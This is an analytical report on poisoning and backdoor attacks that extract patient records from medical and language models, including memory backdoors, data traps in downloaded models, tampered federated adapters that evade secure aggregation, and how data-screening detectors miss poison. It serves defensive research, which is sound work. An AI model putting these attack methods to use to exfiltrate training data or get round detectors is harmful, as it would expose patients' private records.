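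Without poisoning, the attacker never recovered a secret. With fifty poison samples made of random sentences, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time. When the attacker knew that the secret would follow a biography, poisoning with invented text about Alexander Hamilton succeeded 40% of the time, even though the text had little in common with the target's biography. The highest success rate was about 80%.

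In the standard setup, the secret appeared twice in the fine-tuning data, and Panda and colleagues report that the second appearance often more than doubled the attack's success rate. Clinical notes are at particular risk because they contain so much copied text, so a patient's insurance number might appear many times. Removing duplicates from the poison would not stop the attack, since the invented examples don't have to be identical.

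An attacker without access to the hospital's data could also carry out this attack by poisoning the public text used for pretraining. To test this, the team inserted 50 poison samples at different points in pretraining, then trained the model on clean text before it saw the secret. After 10,000 clean steps, the attack's success rate was about 30% if the poison had been inserted a third of the way through pretraining and almost 10% if it had been inserted at the end. Eastmere downloaded its language model, so it could be exposed even if its own 400,000 notes were all genuine. But Pythia models haven't had the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might weaken the effect.

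The timing of the secret also matters. With 100 poison samples, the model could still reproduce the secret 400 training steps after last training on it, but after 1,000 steps the success rate was zero. If Eastmere fine-tuned in batches of 64 notes, the last 1,000 steps would cover 64,000 notes, or 16% of the total. If its model forgot at the same rate, patients whose notes came earlier would be much safer. Most of the reported success rates are for an attacker who queries the model immediately after it trains on the secret, which an outsider could rarely arrange. The poison also had to come before the secret in all the experiments.

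The attack worked better when the researchers randomly changed the name, age, address and other personal details in the prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to know the original text. This result is less alarming than it looks because most of the experiments planted a single secret. The attack could therefore succeed if the model produced the one number it had memorized, without connecting it to the right person. In a hospital's data, thousands of patients would have numbers in similar sentences, and an attacker would need to know whose number the model had produced. Panda and colleagues found that extracting several secrets is possible but left a thorough study for later.

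### Loss landscape poisoning

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a newer attack that targets particular people and can make a model reveal a secret the attacker has never seen. The attacker knows the text around the secret, such as "SSN number for Alice is", and adds training samples that combine this text with random numbers. These samples raise the model's loss on the wrong numbers, while ordinary training on Alice's genuine record lowers its loss on the right one. Because the right number then has a much lower loss than the wrong ones, a model asked to complete the sentence is likely to choose it.

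The simplest way to raise the loss on the wrong numbers is to alter the training code, but someone with that much access might be able to copy the records directly. The data-only attack, in which the attacker designs poison samples that have a similar effect under normal training, matters more for a hospital.

Al Mamun and colleagues inserted invented Social Security and credit card numbers into the training data, chose 100 of them as targets and added 100 poison samples for each. They counted how many targets each model would produce with a probability above 50%, a threshold that gives an attacker at least a 75% chance of seeing the number in two attempts. Without poison, no model passed this threshold for more than one of the 100 targets. With data-only poisoning, the share ranged from 54% for the smallest model, which has 82 million parameters, to 98–100% for three Llama models with 1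 to 13 billion parameters. Average scores on six general reasoning tests stayed close to those of the clean models. The paper's introduction reports up to 86% for language models, which doesn't match any single model's result at this threshold.

They also tested three models that read both images and text. The targets were 100 medical forms, each with a patient's Social Security, credit card or phone number. By the same measure, the data-only attack succeeded for 83% to 90% of them. The patients were fictional, and the attacker already had the rest of the form, including the name and medical details. The attack therefore used known medical details to recover identity numbers, but a hospital would usually worry more about someone who has an identity number and wants the medical details.

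The attacker needs to know a good deal beforehand:

- the format of the record, such as a nine-digit number in a certain field
- the text or form that surrounds the secret, including whatever identifies the patient
- for the data-only version, the design of the hospital's model, because the attacker prepares the poison on a stand-in model of the same architecture

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a September 2026 paper, likewise describes the method as working "given known record prefixes". A hospital that uses a standard note template and a popular open model would already have revealed part of this information, though it could still keep the exact wording of individual notes private.

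The experiments also favoured the attacker because training ran for 20 passes over the data, while Ronaghi and colleagues made only three over their clinical notes. More passes usually mean more memorization, so the attack might be weaker on a model trained for fewer passes. The amount of poison also mattered, and adding much more made the attack less effective.

### One dishonest partner in ten

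Al Mamun and colleagues also ran the attack in federated learning, with ten participants who each had 10,000 training samples. One dishonest participant targeted 100 secrets that others held. It never saw those secrets, but it controlled its own training, so it could use the stronger version of the attack, which alters the training procedure. After training, the shared language models assigned a probability above 50% to most of the secrets (83% to 100% of them), compared with at most 7% of them without the attack. The results were similar for models that read medical forms.

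In this setup, all of the dishonest participant's data was poison. An inspector would probably spot that quickly, but the server can only examine the model updates. The researchers tried four existing defences on a small GPT-2 model:

| Defence | What it examines | Stopped the attack? | Excluded honest participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Krum | Distance between updates | No | Yes |
| FreqFed | Frequency patterns in the updates | No | No |
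| Mesas | Several statistical tests | Yes | Yes |
| AlignIns | Direction of each update | Yes | No |

M-Krum kept the malicious update and removed honest ones, even when the server used only three of the ten updates. AlignIns gave the best result, but the test involved one attacker and one model design, and the attacker did not specifically try to imitate the direction of an honest update. A group of hospitals could start with AlignIns, but should test it on its own model with a planted attack before relying on it.

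Differential privacy also stopped the poisoned model from writing out the secret. A different way of querying the model ranked the true number first only at settings that provided no mathematical privacy guarantee, although the abstract says this method gets around the defence.

### How far this applies to patient records

None of these experiments used real patient records. The closest test on health-related data is in *TabPATE* (2026), which studied language models that classify table rows using labelled examples in the prompt. Adding 20 mislabelled copies of a row raised the average AUC for membership inference from 0.73 to 0.96 across several datasets. The attack was less accurate on the blood donation dataset, where the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.83. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 1.1% of that dataset's members without poison, almost none with 5 or 10 copies, and 15% with 20.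 The poison was in the prompt, so the result supports the general principle but doesn't show how a model trained on poisoned hospital records would behave.

The attacks may also work differently on larger models and datasets. The GPT-2 models in *Truth Serum* were tiny by current standards, and Panda and colleagues found more leakage in larger models, so a modern language model may leak more than those early results suggest. For images, the attack depends on the network fitting individual mislabelled copies. The *Truth Serum* image networks made 100 passes over 25,000 photographs plus the poison. A network that made only a few passes over Eastmere's million X-rays might not learn eight copies well enough for the attack to work.

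The kind of secret probably matters most. The text experiments tried to recover long random numbers, which nobody could guess from the rest of the record. A diagnosis has only a few plausible values, and a patient's age, drugs and symptoms make some much more likely than others. Having fewer possibilities to rule out could help an attacker, but it is also harder to tell whether the model memorized a diagnosis or inferred it. To test this on clinical notes, researchers would need to poison some patients' notes and compare how often the model reveals those patients' true diagnoses with how often it does so for similar patients outside the training data. Ronaghi and colleagues made this comparison for a model trained without poison.

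## How a trigger can make a model return stored patient records

A memory backdoor makes a model output a record from its training data when the input contains the right trigger. The triggers form an index, so an attacker can go through them in order to extract the records one by one. By contrast, the poisoning attacks in *Truth Serum* only make a model memorize a record more strongly, and the attacker still has to infer or guess its content from the model's answers.

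### Who could plant such a trigger

To teach a model this behaviour, someone has to train it on each trigger paired with the record it should return. The record therefore has to be available during training, which rules out most outsiders who can only contribute data. The clinic that trains a classifier jointly with Eastmere could add mislabelled X-rays, but it could only plant triggers that return its own patients' images, because it couldn't pair a trigger with an Eastmere X-ray it has never seen.

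One likely attacker is an insider who can see the data but can't take it out. Suppose Eastmere lets an analyst work on its 400,000 notes in a locked environment that blocks copying and downloads but allows finished models to leave. The analyst might use a backdoor to get around this, storing notes in a model and reading them out after its release. Amit, Levy and Mirsky demonstrated this kind of theft in 2024 by training networks to do a second, hidden task when run backwards. The networks looked like legitimate models but also held specific training samples.

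The other route is to alter the training code so that it creates the pairs itself, which means the attacker doesn't need to see the records first. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that compromised model code is enough to steal secrets, such as personal identifiers, from the data an organization uses to fine-tune a model offline. Keeping the training computer off the internet therefore doesn't help if the attacker can later reach the resulting model.

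Whether someone could plant a memory backdoor through data alone depends on the type of model. An ordinary classifier's training file has room for only one label per image, so it can't specify a patient's X-ray as the correct output. A language model's training file pairs text with text, so an insider who can write to it could add a trigger followed by a real note. But that note would appear twice in the file, and a search for duplicates might find it. The search wouldn't find pairs that code creates during training, because they are never written to the file.

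### How the index works

The most detailed work on the subject is *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, by Luzon, Amit and colleagues, presented at a security conference in 2026. An earlier version described an attacker who tampers with one organization's training and later queries the finished model. In the 2026 version, the attacker is the central server in federated learning, which sends altered training code to the participants.

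In both versions the code adds a second goal to training. The model has to reduce

[loss on its ordinary task] + λ × [difference between its output for each trigger and the record that trigger should return]

The number λ sets how much memorization counts relative to the ordinary task. Both tasks use the same parameters, so the model has limited room for records, and storing more records makes each copy worse.

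The index follows a rule, so the attacker can count through it without taking a list of triggers out of the hospital. Past the last stored record, the image models returned noise, which let the attacker find where the index ended. Luzon and colleagues treat this noise as good evidence, though not a guarantee, that an image returned from within the index is real.

The size of the model's output limits how much one query can reveal. Suppose Eastmere's classifier takes greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels and returns a score for each of 16 labels. A memory backdoor could use the 16 scores to carry the brightness of 16 pixels, so the attacker would need 4,096 queries to rebuild one X-ray. The attacker would also need to see the scores, or probabilities from which to estimate them, so this method would not work if the system showed only the most likely label.

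### Brain scans and photographs

A segmentation model marks the part of an image that shows a particular feature, such as a tumour. Its output is an image as large as its input, so a single query can return a whole stored picture. In the earlier version of the paper, Luzon and colleagues used altered code to train such a model on a brain-MRI dataset with about 3,000 training images, and recovered the entire set.

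The backdoor reduced the model's ordinary performance by 4.2% according to the earlier version, and by 3% according to the 2026 abstract. Without a backdoor, the model had a Dice score of 0.877. The Dice score measures how well the area the model marks overlaps with the correct one, and 1 is a perfect match. A loss of 3% or 4.2% would lower the score to about 0.85 or 0.84, and a hospital could easily mistake that drop for normal variation between training runs.

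This is the most worrying result for medicine, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The images measured 128 by 128 pixels, and training ran for up to 500 passes over the data. An MRI scan has many slices, so 3,000 images probably come from far fewer patients. The trigger was also conspicuous, and one that could be hidden in an ordinary image failed completely on the segmentation model.

Image classifiers paid a higher price. The researchers tested several on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, again with altered code. These are the results for a vision transformer. Similarity is a standard measure (SSIM) on which 1 means that the recovered image is identical to the original, and the ranges cover several variants of the trigger:

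| Images stored | Clean accuracy | Similarity to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | not applicable |
| 2,000 | 61.9% | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 62.2% | 0.92 |
| 12,000 | 60–62% | 0.72–0.75 |
| 15,000 | 59–63% | 0.66–0.70 |

Accuracy fell by more than nine points with 2,000 images and hardly changed with more, while the recovered images became steadily worse. That drop is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the attack doesn't significantly compromise a model's main task. A hospital with a trusted model for comparison would notice it. However, a developer who had only trained with the altered code would never see the 71.4% accuracy reached without it, and might assume 62% was the best the design could do.

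Convolutional networks held far fewer images. One stored 200 with a similarity of 0.72, and its accuracy fell by only about two points. In a separate test on handwritten digits, overloaded models returned an average picture of each digit instead of individual examples. An average of many chest X-rays would not identify anyone, so an overloaded model may leak less about each patient than the number of stored images suggests.

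### Text

In the earlier version of the paper, Luzon and colleagues tested a language model with 783 million parameters, assuming that an organization fine-tunes it with a compromised software library. The trigger was a fixed phrase followed by a code that served as the index. The library added trigger-and-record pairs equal to 30% of each training batch. Luzon and colleagues state that poisoning the fine-tuning data could have the same effect, but they did not test this separately.

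One dataset contained programming problems with their solutions. The researchers stored between 1,000 and 10,000 samples in the model, then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each returned program did the same thing as the original. GPT-4o judged that 95% to 97% did. The queries didn't describe the problems, so the model that returned the programs is very unlikely to have solved each one afresh. Programs with different text can do the same thing, however, so the figure doesn't show how many were exact copies. The model's success rate on programming problems, its normal work, also fell from 31% to about 28%.

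The attack mostly failed on the other dataset, which consisted of general instructions and answers in English. The researchers scored how close each output was in meaning to the stored sample and counted a score above 0.9 as nearly perfect. Only 20% to 27% of outputs passed that threshold, and only 29% to 37% passed a threshold of 0.5.

Clinical notes resemble the second dataset more than the first, although neither contained medical text. If Eastmere's model behaved the same way, an attacker who stored 5,000 notes would get about 1,350 of them back in nearly their original form. That would still be a serious breach, but the attacker would have trouble telling those notes from the other 3,650 outputs. Even a note that scores high for similar meaning could still have the wrong dose or date.

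The earlier results for English text don't support the 2026 abstract's stronger claim that the attack guarantees exact recovery and avoids made-up text. Slides from the team's 2026 talk also show that success with language models falls as the number of stolen samples grows, whereas the earlier figures for code stayed almost flat up to 10,000 samples.

### When the server supplies the training code

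The federated version is a risk for hospitals that train a model together and let one party supply the software. The altered code stores some of a hospital's records in the hospital's local model, and the ordinary model update carries them to the server. The server adds the update to its existing parameters and can then query the result in private. According to Luzon and colleagues, several rounds are enough to steal a participant's entire dataset.

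The server targets one hospital per round and leaves that hospital's update out of the shared model. The shared model therefore stays as accurate as before, and a hospital testing only that model would find nothing wrong. It would be better to test the local model, since it has to store the records as well as perform its usual task. A hospital could train a second local model on the same records with code it trusts and compare the two.

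According to the slides, the training code used in federated learning needs to be inspected. But the change is small, according to the abstract, and a participant checking the code could easily miss it. Hospitals could rely less on these checks by agreeing on one version of the code, having someone other than the server's operator review it, and refusing any later change that hasn't gone through the same review.

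### Detecting the triggers by their entropy

A classifier with a memory backdoor gives unusual answers when it returns part of a picture. For a normal X-ray, most of the probability usually goes to one or two labels. A patch of an image spreads the numbers differently. Luzon and colleagues propose measuring this with entropy, which for probabilities p₁ to p_K is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

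If Eastmere's classifier gives one label 97% and each of the other 15 labels 0.2%, the entropy is about 0.3 bits. If it gives all 16 labels the same probability, the entropy is 4 bits, the maximum. The hospital would measure the mean and standard deviation of the entropy on trusted images, then flag any query whose entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With a mean of 0.6 bits and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, it would flag anything above 1.85 bits.

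The researchers tried this on three classifiers of everyday photographs, applying it to the input image as well as to the output. The table gives the AUC:

| What the check examines | Conspicuous trigger | Trigger hidden in an ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 1.00 | 0.55–0.59 |
| Model's output | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |

Checking the output is the better choice because it worked on both types of trigger. The model also returned worse copies of the images with the hidden trigger. With 2,000 images stored in the vision transformer, the copies' similarity to the originals was 0.69, compared with 0.98 for the conspicuous trigger.

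A hospital needs to know how many false alarms to expect, which an AUC doesn't show. If the entropy of ordinary inputs followed a bell curve, the 2.5 rule would flag 1.2% of them, or about 12 a day at a hospital that reads 1,000 X-rays daily. An X-ray with four equally likely findings has an entropy of 2 bits, so many of those alarms would probably be difficult cases. But an attacker who needs 4,096 queries to rebuild one X-ray would set off about 2,000 alarms even if the check caught only half the queries. A hospital could therefore ignore isolated alarms and investigate clusters from one account.

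The check is much less promising for the brain-MRI model. It relies on telling a classifier's normal answers apart from pieces of a picture, but a segmentation model always returns a picture. The published entropy results cover only classifiers. One query can also return an entire image, so the hospital would have fewer chances to catch the attacker.

The researchers recommend removing random-looking strings from prompts before a language model reads them, but they give no test results for this. Hospital text contains many such strings, including record numbers, device serial numbers and laboratory codes, and deleting them could damage a discharge summary. The researchers also expect later triggers to be harder to spot.

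None of these checks works on queries the hospital never sees. An analyst who leaves with a copy of the model can query it at home, and a federated server can query the copy it rebuilds from an update. Eastmere would have to find the backdoor before releasing the model, using the model scanners discussed later.

### Downloaded models that capture fine-tuning data

The supplier of a pretrained model has no access to the hospital's records, so it can't pair them with triggers. But it can alter the model's parameters so that fine-tuning leaves records behind in a readable form, or makes their use in training easier to detect. Researchers call this a privacy backdoor, and two teams described different kinds in 2024.

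Wen and colleagues made membership inference easier. According to *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024), their attack needs only query access to the fine-tuned model. As with any membership test, the supplier can test only records it already has.

Feng and Tramèr recovered the fine-tuning data itself from changes in the model's weights and biases. A unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a number b called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If exactly one record activates the unit during a step of simple training, the weights change by −c × x and the bias changes by −c, where c is the same number in both. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives x, the record.

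For example, if three pixels have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and c is 0.1, the weights change by −0.02, −0.05 and −0.09, and the bias changes by −0.1. The supplier knows the original parameters, so it can subtract them from the fine-tuned ones to find these changes, then divide each weight's change by the bias's change to recover the three brightnesses.

In normal fine-tuning, thousands of other records would activate the same unit and blur the one it had captured. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed units that shut off after capturing one record, which they call data traps. In a small network trained on photographs, most of the images they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals. In larger image and text models, they recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples.

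A trap can fail to shut, and later records then usually corrupt the record it holds. In the team's analysis of the small network, a trap fails to shut when the model classifies the captured record correctly, which has a probability of about 1/C with C labels. With 1,000 labels, 99.9% of traps would shut, but only about half would if the labels were just "normal" and "collapsed lung". A hospital classifier with few labels might therefore leak fewer records than the general results suggest, though dozens of traps could still capture records from many patients.

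What the supplier can learn depends on what it can reach after fine-tuning:

| Attack | Access after fine-tuning | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Queries | Whether a given record was in the data, with more certainty than before |
| Feng and Tramèr, data traps | A copy of the parameters | Whole fine-tuning records |
| Feng and Tramèr, queries only | Queries | Membership with 100% accuracy, and whole records only from simple models |

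The perfect membership result is possible because the supplier can prepare part of the model to change only if one particular record appears in the fine-tuning data. Differential privacy limits how clearly such a change can show, but Feng and Tramèr found that a tampered model leaked close to the theoretical maximum. Developers often choose loose privacy settings because they assume real attackers fall far short of that maximum, which isn't a safe assumption for a model from an untrusted source.

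These results should affect how a hospital shares a fine-tuned model. If Eastmere publishes its model for other hospitals to use, the original supplier can download the parameters and recover patient records from any traps it planted. If Eastmere keeps the parameters private and lets outsiders only query the model, the supplier is mostly limited to membership inference. Feng and Tramèr studied only classifiers whose owners fine-tuned every parameter. They left partial fine-tuning, which trains only a small part of a model, for later work, and they did not test models that write text, such as the one Eastmere uses for discharge summaries.

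### A server that reads records from the updates

*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models and to a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation. Hospitals that fine-tune a language model together usually freeze most of it and train only small add-on modules, called adapters. In this attack, the server tampers with an adapter before sending it out, so that a hospital's records leave separate traces in the adapter's parameters. The hospital trains the adapter and returns the changes, and the server calculates the text of the records from them.

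The attack needs no trigger because the server receives the parameter changes directly during normal training. A trigger is a way to get stored data out through a model's answers, and this server never has to query the model. Monitoring prompts or checking the entropy of answers would therefore not detect the attack.

The researchers simulated ten participants with 800 records each. The target's records were spread over 2,000 slots in the adapter, and the server tried to recover them after a single round. The abstract gives a recovery rate of 59% to 79%, although the individual results range from 53% to 80%. One of the four datasets, emrQA-mSQuAD, contains questions and answers about detailed text from medical records. The results for it cover four language models and two common rules for updating parameters:

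| Update rule | Medical records recovered | Average similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 69–80% | 0.96–0.97 |
| AdamW | 72–75% | 0.77–0.85 |

SGD changes parameters in direct proportion to the quantities the server needs, which made many reconstructions almost perfect. AdamW, which is more common for language models, rescales the changes and loses some information. In one reconstruction from another dataset, a passage about Beyoncé had odd prepositions and pronouns, but the month, the year and most of the places were correct. A clinical note with similar errors could still reveal a diagnosis, though a reader couldn't trust every "no" or "not".

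Some records are lost because two land in the same slot and mix. If 800 records fell at random into 2,000 equally likely slots, each would have a (1 − 1/2,000)⁷⁹⁹ chance, or about 67%, of having a slot to itself. With 3,000 slots, the chance would be about 77%. Shi and colleagues likewise found that recovery improved with more slots and worsened with more records.

To arrange the slots, the server needs reference text that resembles the hospital's. When the researchers used a different dataset as the reference, recovery on two medical targets fell to between 25% and 65%. They suggest that reference text from the same field works better, but the results are mixed, since text from general encyclopedia-style questions worked better on the medical-record data than text from consumer health questions. The format and length of the text may matter as much as the subject. If so, a server could do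 reasonably well without real clinical notes.

Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all participants' updates. The attack gets around this protection by sending the target a working version of the tampered module and everyone else a version that hardly changes during training. The sum then consists almost entirely of the target's update. Recovery stayed about the same with 5 to 25 participants.

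Hospitals could detect this trick with a simple check, because the server has to send different files to different participants. Each hospital could compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of its file, and compare it with the others' without going through the server. If the server sent everyone the same module to avoid detection, 8,000 records would be spread across 2,000 slots, and only about 2% of the records would be alone in a slot. The server would then need a much larger module or would recover fewer records. It also couldn't match each record to a hospital unless the text identified the hospital.

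Testing the model's accuracy would do little to reveal the tampering. In a news-classification test, GPT-2's accuracy with the tampered adapter was between 1.1 points lower and 0.7 points higher than without it. The adapter is easier to recognize. Shi and colleagues propose looking for repeated rows of parameters and unusual bias values, but they don't test this, and they expect attackers to adapt, though doing so would weaken the attack somewhat. The adapter also uses an activation function that the team invented, so hospitals would have to accept unfamiliar code along with the parameters.

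A group of hospitals could also agree to train only adapters that use LoRA, a popular method that compresses the changes to each layer, and reject any other module. This would block the attack in its published form. The attack still worked when the rest of the model used LoRA, but the tampered module itself couldn't use it because the compression would destroy too much of the stored text. The hospitals could enforce the rule by comparing the list of trainable parameters with the agreed design before each round.

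## Screening the data before training

Someone who adds or relabels training records usually leaves traces that a data team can look for before it trains the model it plans to use. Which traces depends on the attack:

| Attack | Trace in the training data | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with changed labels | Examples that share a trigger and have the wrong label | Activation clustering or spectral signatures, then re-reading labels |
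| Backdoor with correct labels | A shared trigger only | Origin records, since statistical detectors often fail |
| Poisoning for membership inference | Repeated records with a wrong label | Duplicate search that compares labels |
| Poisoning for data extraction | Many records that share a form but carry random values | Duplicate search that ignores the values |
| Altered training code or starting model | None | Checks on the code and the model |

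### Where each record came from

NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the main official guidance on protecting training data. The three US agencies wrote it with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages operators of critical infrastructure, which in the US includes hospitals, to review the guidance.

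The guidance recommends keeping an append-only record (people can add entries but can't edit or delete old ones) of where data came from and how it changed. Whoever changes the data signs the change digitally, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.

At Eastmere, every X-ray should match an examination in a scanner's log, every note should match a visit, and every label should have a named author. Invented records, such as the biographies used in neural phishing, would fail this check because they describe people who never visited the hospital.

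Poison samples can pass screening if they come from a technician's real X-rays or from patients paid to give false histories, because those entries are valid. The record of who filed each entry is still useful later. Once the team finds one poison sample, it can pull everything else the same person filed.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest asking outside suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no known compromised data. This gives limited protection, since an honest supplier can unknowingly certify poisoned data.

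### Freezing the approved version

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that changes if someone alters even one pixel or letter. Eastmere could hash every file when it approves the dataset, sign the list of hashes, store it apart from the data and recalculate the hashes just before training. If someone altered 250 files in between, comparing the old and new hashes would identify all 250. The joint guidance advises stopping the training run and auditing the database if such a check fails.

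Hashes also protect downloads. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can replace the images there. According to the guidance, buying enough addresses to poison a collection often costs about $1,000 and can cost as little as $60. If the collection's curator publishes a hash for each image, the hospital can discard any download that doesn't match.

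A hash reliably detects changes made to a file after the hash was calculated, but not poison that was already there. Eastmere should therefore hash images as early as possible, ideally as they leave the scanner. Routine resizing or cropping also changes the hash, so the guidance recommends storing each edited version as a new entry with a note of the change.

The NSA, CISA and FBI give no measurements of how much poisoning these steps prevent. They also recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison so that the model forgets it, but Souly and colleagues found that this did little against a backdoor. Adding clean data can also make the poison harder to detect, because it becomes a smaller share of the data.

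### Repeated records and conflicting labels

Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes. Cropping an X-ray or saving it at lower quality changes its hash, so software must compare the images themselves to find near-copies. The guidance recommends looking for both, mainly because duplicates make a model less accurate on new cases.

Duplicates are also the clearest sign of the membership attack in *Truth Serum*, which can work with eight mislabelled copies of one patient's record. If Eastmere holds the original X-ray, a search would find nine near-identical images, one labelled "normal" and eight labelled "collapsed lung". If it doesn't, the search would find only the eight copies, all with the same wrong label. Someone should therefore re-read any image that appears several times, even when its labels agree.

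Hospital data contains many innocent duplicates. Two systems may store the same X-ray, two doctors may interpret it differently, and notes contain copied text. Eight copies of one image from a single account in one week would be much harder to explain.

Loss landscape poisoning, which is meant to extract a person's identity number, uses 100 samples that repeat the text around that number and follow it with random digits. A search for whole duplicates would miss these samples because the digits differ in each one. The team can find them by replacing every number with a placeholder and looking for text that becomes identical. The team can also look for names followed by conflicting insurance numbers, since a patient normally has one number in all their notes and a hundred would stand out. This check should cover only fields that ought to stay the same, because blood pressures and doses do change.

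Neural phishing is harder to find this way because its examples can differ in wording, and each invented person may have only one number. Matching notes to real visits is a better check, but neither check covers the text used to pretrain a downloaded model.

These searches are worth running because they require few resources and look for what the attacks need to work, but their detection rates on hospital data are unknown.

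### Comparing the contributing hospitals

The team should check each hospital's data separately, because poison samples from one hospital make up a larger share of its records than of the combined data. Suppose Eastmere's million X-rays come equally from ten hospitals, and the labels a program extracts from the radiologists' reports differ from the stored labels for 1% of images. Each hospital would have about 1,000 mismatches, with a standard deviation of about 31 from chance alone. If someone changed the labels of 250 images at one hospital, its total would rise to about 1,250, eight standard deviations above normal. The combined total would rise from 10,000 to about 10,250, only 2.5 standard deviations above normal.

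Disagreement rates at real hospitals vary by more than chance because hospitals have different patients, equipment and labelling habits. If the rates normally ranged from 0.8% to 1.4%, a rate of 1.25% would not stand out. Comparing each hospital with its own earlier months removes much of this variation. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest a similar test for models in use, where gradual changes usually reflect changing conditions and abrupt ones are more likely to mean tampering. A new scanner can also cause an abrupt change, so a jump justifies examining the new records but doesn't prove an attack.

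The team should also compare how many images have each label, though this catches only some attacks. When Truong and colleagues poisoned their data, each poison sample replaced an image that already had the target label, so the totals stayed the same.

### Activation clustering

A team can use statistical detectors to look for poison samples without knowing the trigger. Two of the best known detectors need a trained neural network, so the team first trains a temporary one on the suspect data. This network may contain the backdoor, so nobody should use it on patients.

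Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed these steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network calculates its answer.
3. Separate the examples by label and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
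4. Split the examples with each label into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that places each example with the nearer of two group averages.
5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The method works because the network labels clean and poisoned X-rays "normal" for different reasons. It detects the features of a healthy chest in an ordinary X-ray, but when a collapsed lung has been marked, it detects the mark, and the activations usually still contain signs of the collapsed lung. The poisoned samples therefore form a separate group.

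The last step is necessary because k-means splits even clean data into two groups. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to judge the groups. A group much smaller than the other is suspicious, since clean classes never split more unevenly than 70/30 in their tests. A wide gap between the groups is also suspicious. The most reliable method was to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to label that group. If it classifies most of the removed "normal" X-rays as collapsed lungs, their stored labels are probably wrong.

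A person can also inspect the groups. In a test on film reviews, the trigger phrase was among the most characteristic words of the poisoned group. The same method could help with clinical notes.

With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits almost perfectly. Clustering the raw images was right only 58.6% of the time, so the activations are essential. However, poison made up about 10% or more of the affected class in all these tests, far more than a hospital should expect.

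### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from similar activations but give each example a score instead of sorting the examples into groups. For each label, they subtract the average activations and find the direction v in which the examples vary most. The score measures how far an example lies from the average in that direction:

score = [(example's activations − average activations for its label) · v]²

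They then remove the examples with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

Suppose that in one direction, Eastmere's clean "normal" X-rays average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the poison samples lie around 10. If 5% of the images with this label are poison, the overall average is 0.5. A clean image scores about 1 on average and a poison sample about 91. The poison also raises the variance from 1 to about 5.8, so the method will probably pick this direction.

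The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poison samples to a class of 5,000 photographs. The method often removed all the poison, but removing most of it can be enough. In one of the harder runs, 57 of 250 poison samples remained, yet the retrained network assigned the attacker's label to only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

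### When the detectors miss poison

The first problem for a hospital is that the poison may be too rare to detect. If 900,000 of Eastmere's X-rays are labelled "normal", 250 poison samples make up 0.028% of that class. In the example above, they would raise the variance by only 0.03. The difference between portable and fixed X-ray machines could easily raise it more, and the method would then rank images by machine. Activation clustering has the same weakness, because k-means may also split the class by machine.

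Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate poison from clean data if

(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poison's share of the class and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. With 0.028%, they must be about 147 apart. Detection can succeed at smaller distances, but the proof no longer guarantees it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes later versions that even out the natural variation first, so that a weaker signature stands out.

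Eastmere could also calculate the scores separately for each hospital and month. If one hospital filed 6,000 normal X-rays in the month the attacker added the 250 poison samples, the poison would make up 4% of that batch, close to the shares used in published tests. This wouldn't work if the attacker had spread the samples over several years.

Both detectors can also fail when poison is too common. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested them in 2026 on the small PneumoniaMNIST chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10, with five runs for each setting:

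| Data and poison rate | Poison's share of the target class | AUC of spectral scores | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 4% | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 16% | 0.94 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 28% | 0.89 | 99.5% |
| Photographs, 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 91.6% |
| Photographs, 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 96.0% |
| Photographs, 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0% |

The results on X-rays are encouraging, and clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays. In the last row, however, both detectors failed, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. Clustering probably failed because it flagged a group only if the group contained at most 35% of its class. The paper doesn't explain why the spectral detector failed, but the formula suggests it was because half of the class was poison. The average then lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so images in both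 are equally far from it and get similar scores. Counting the images in each class would have exposed this attack, because the target class had doubled in size.

An AUC can also make a detector look better than it is. In one run on X-rays, 5% of them poisoned, the spectral scores had an AUC of 0.94, which the testing software rated "excellent". But only 31% of the 235 highest-scoring images were poisoned.

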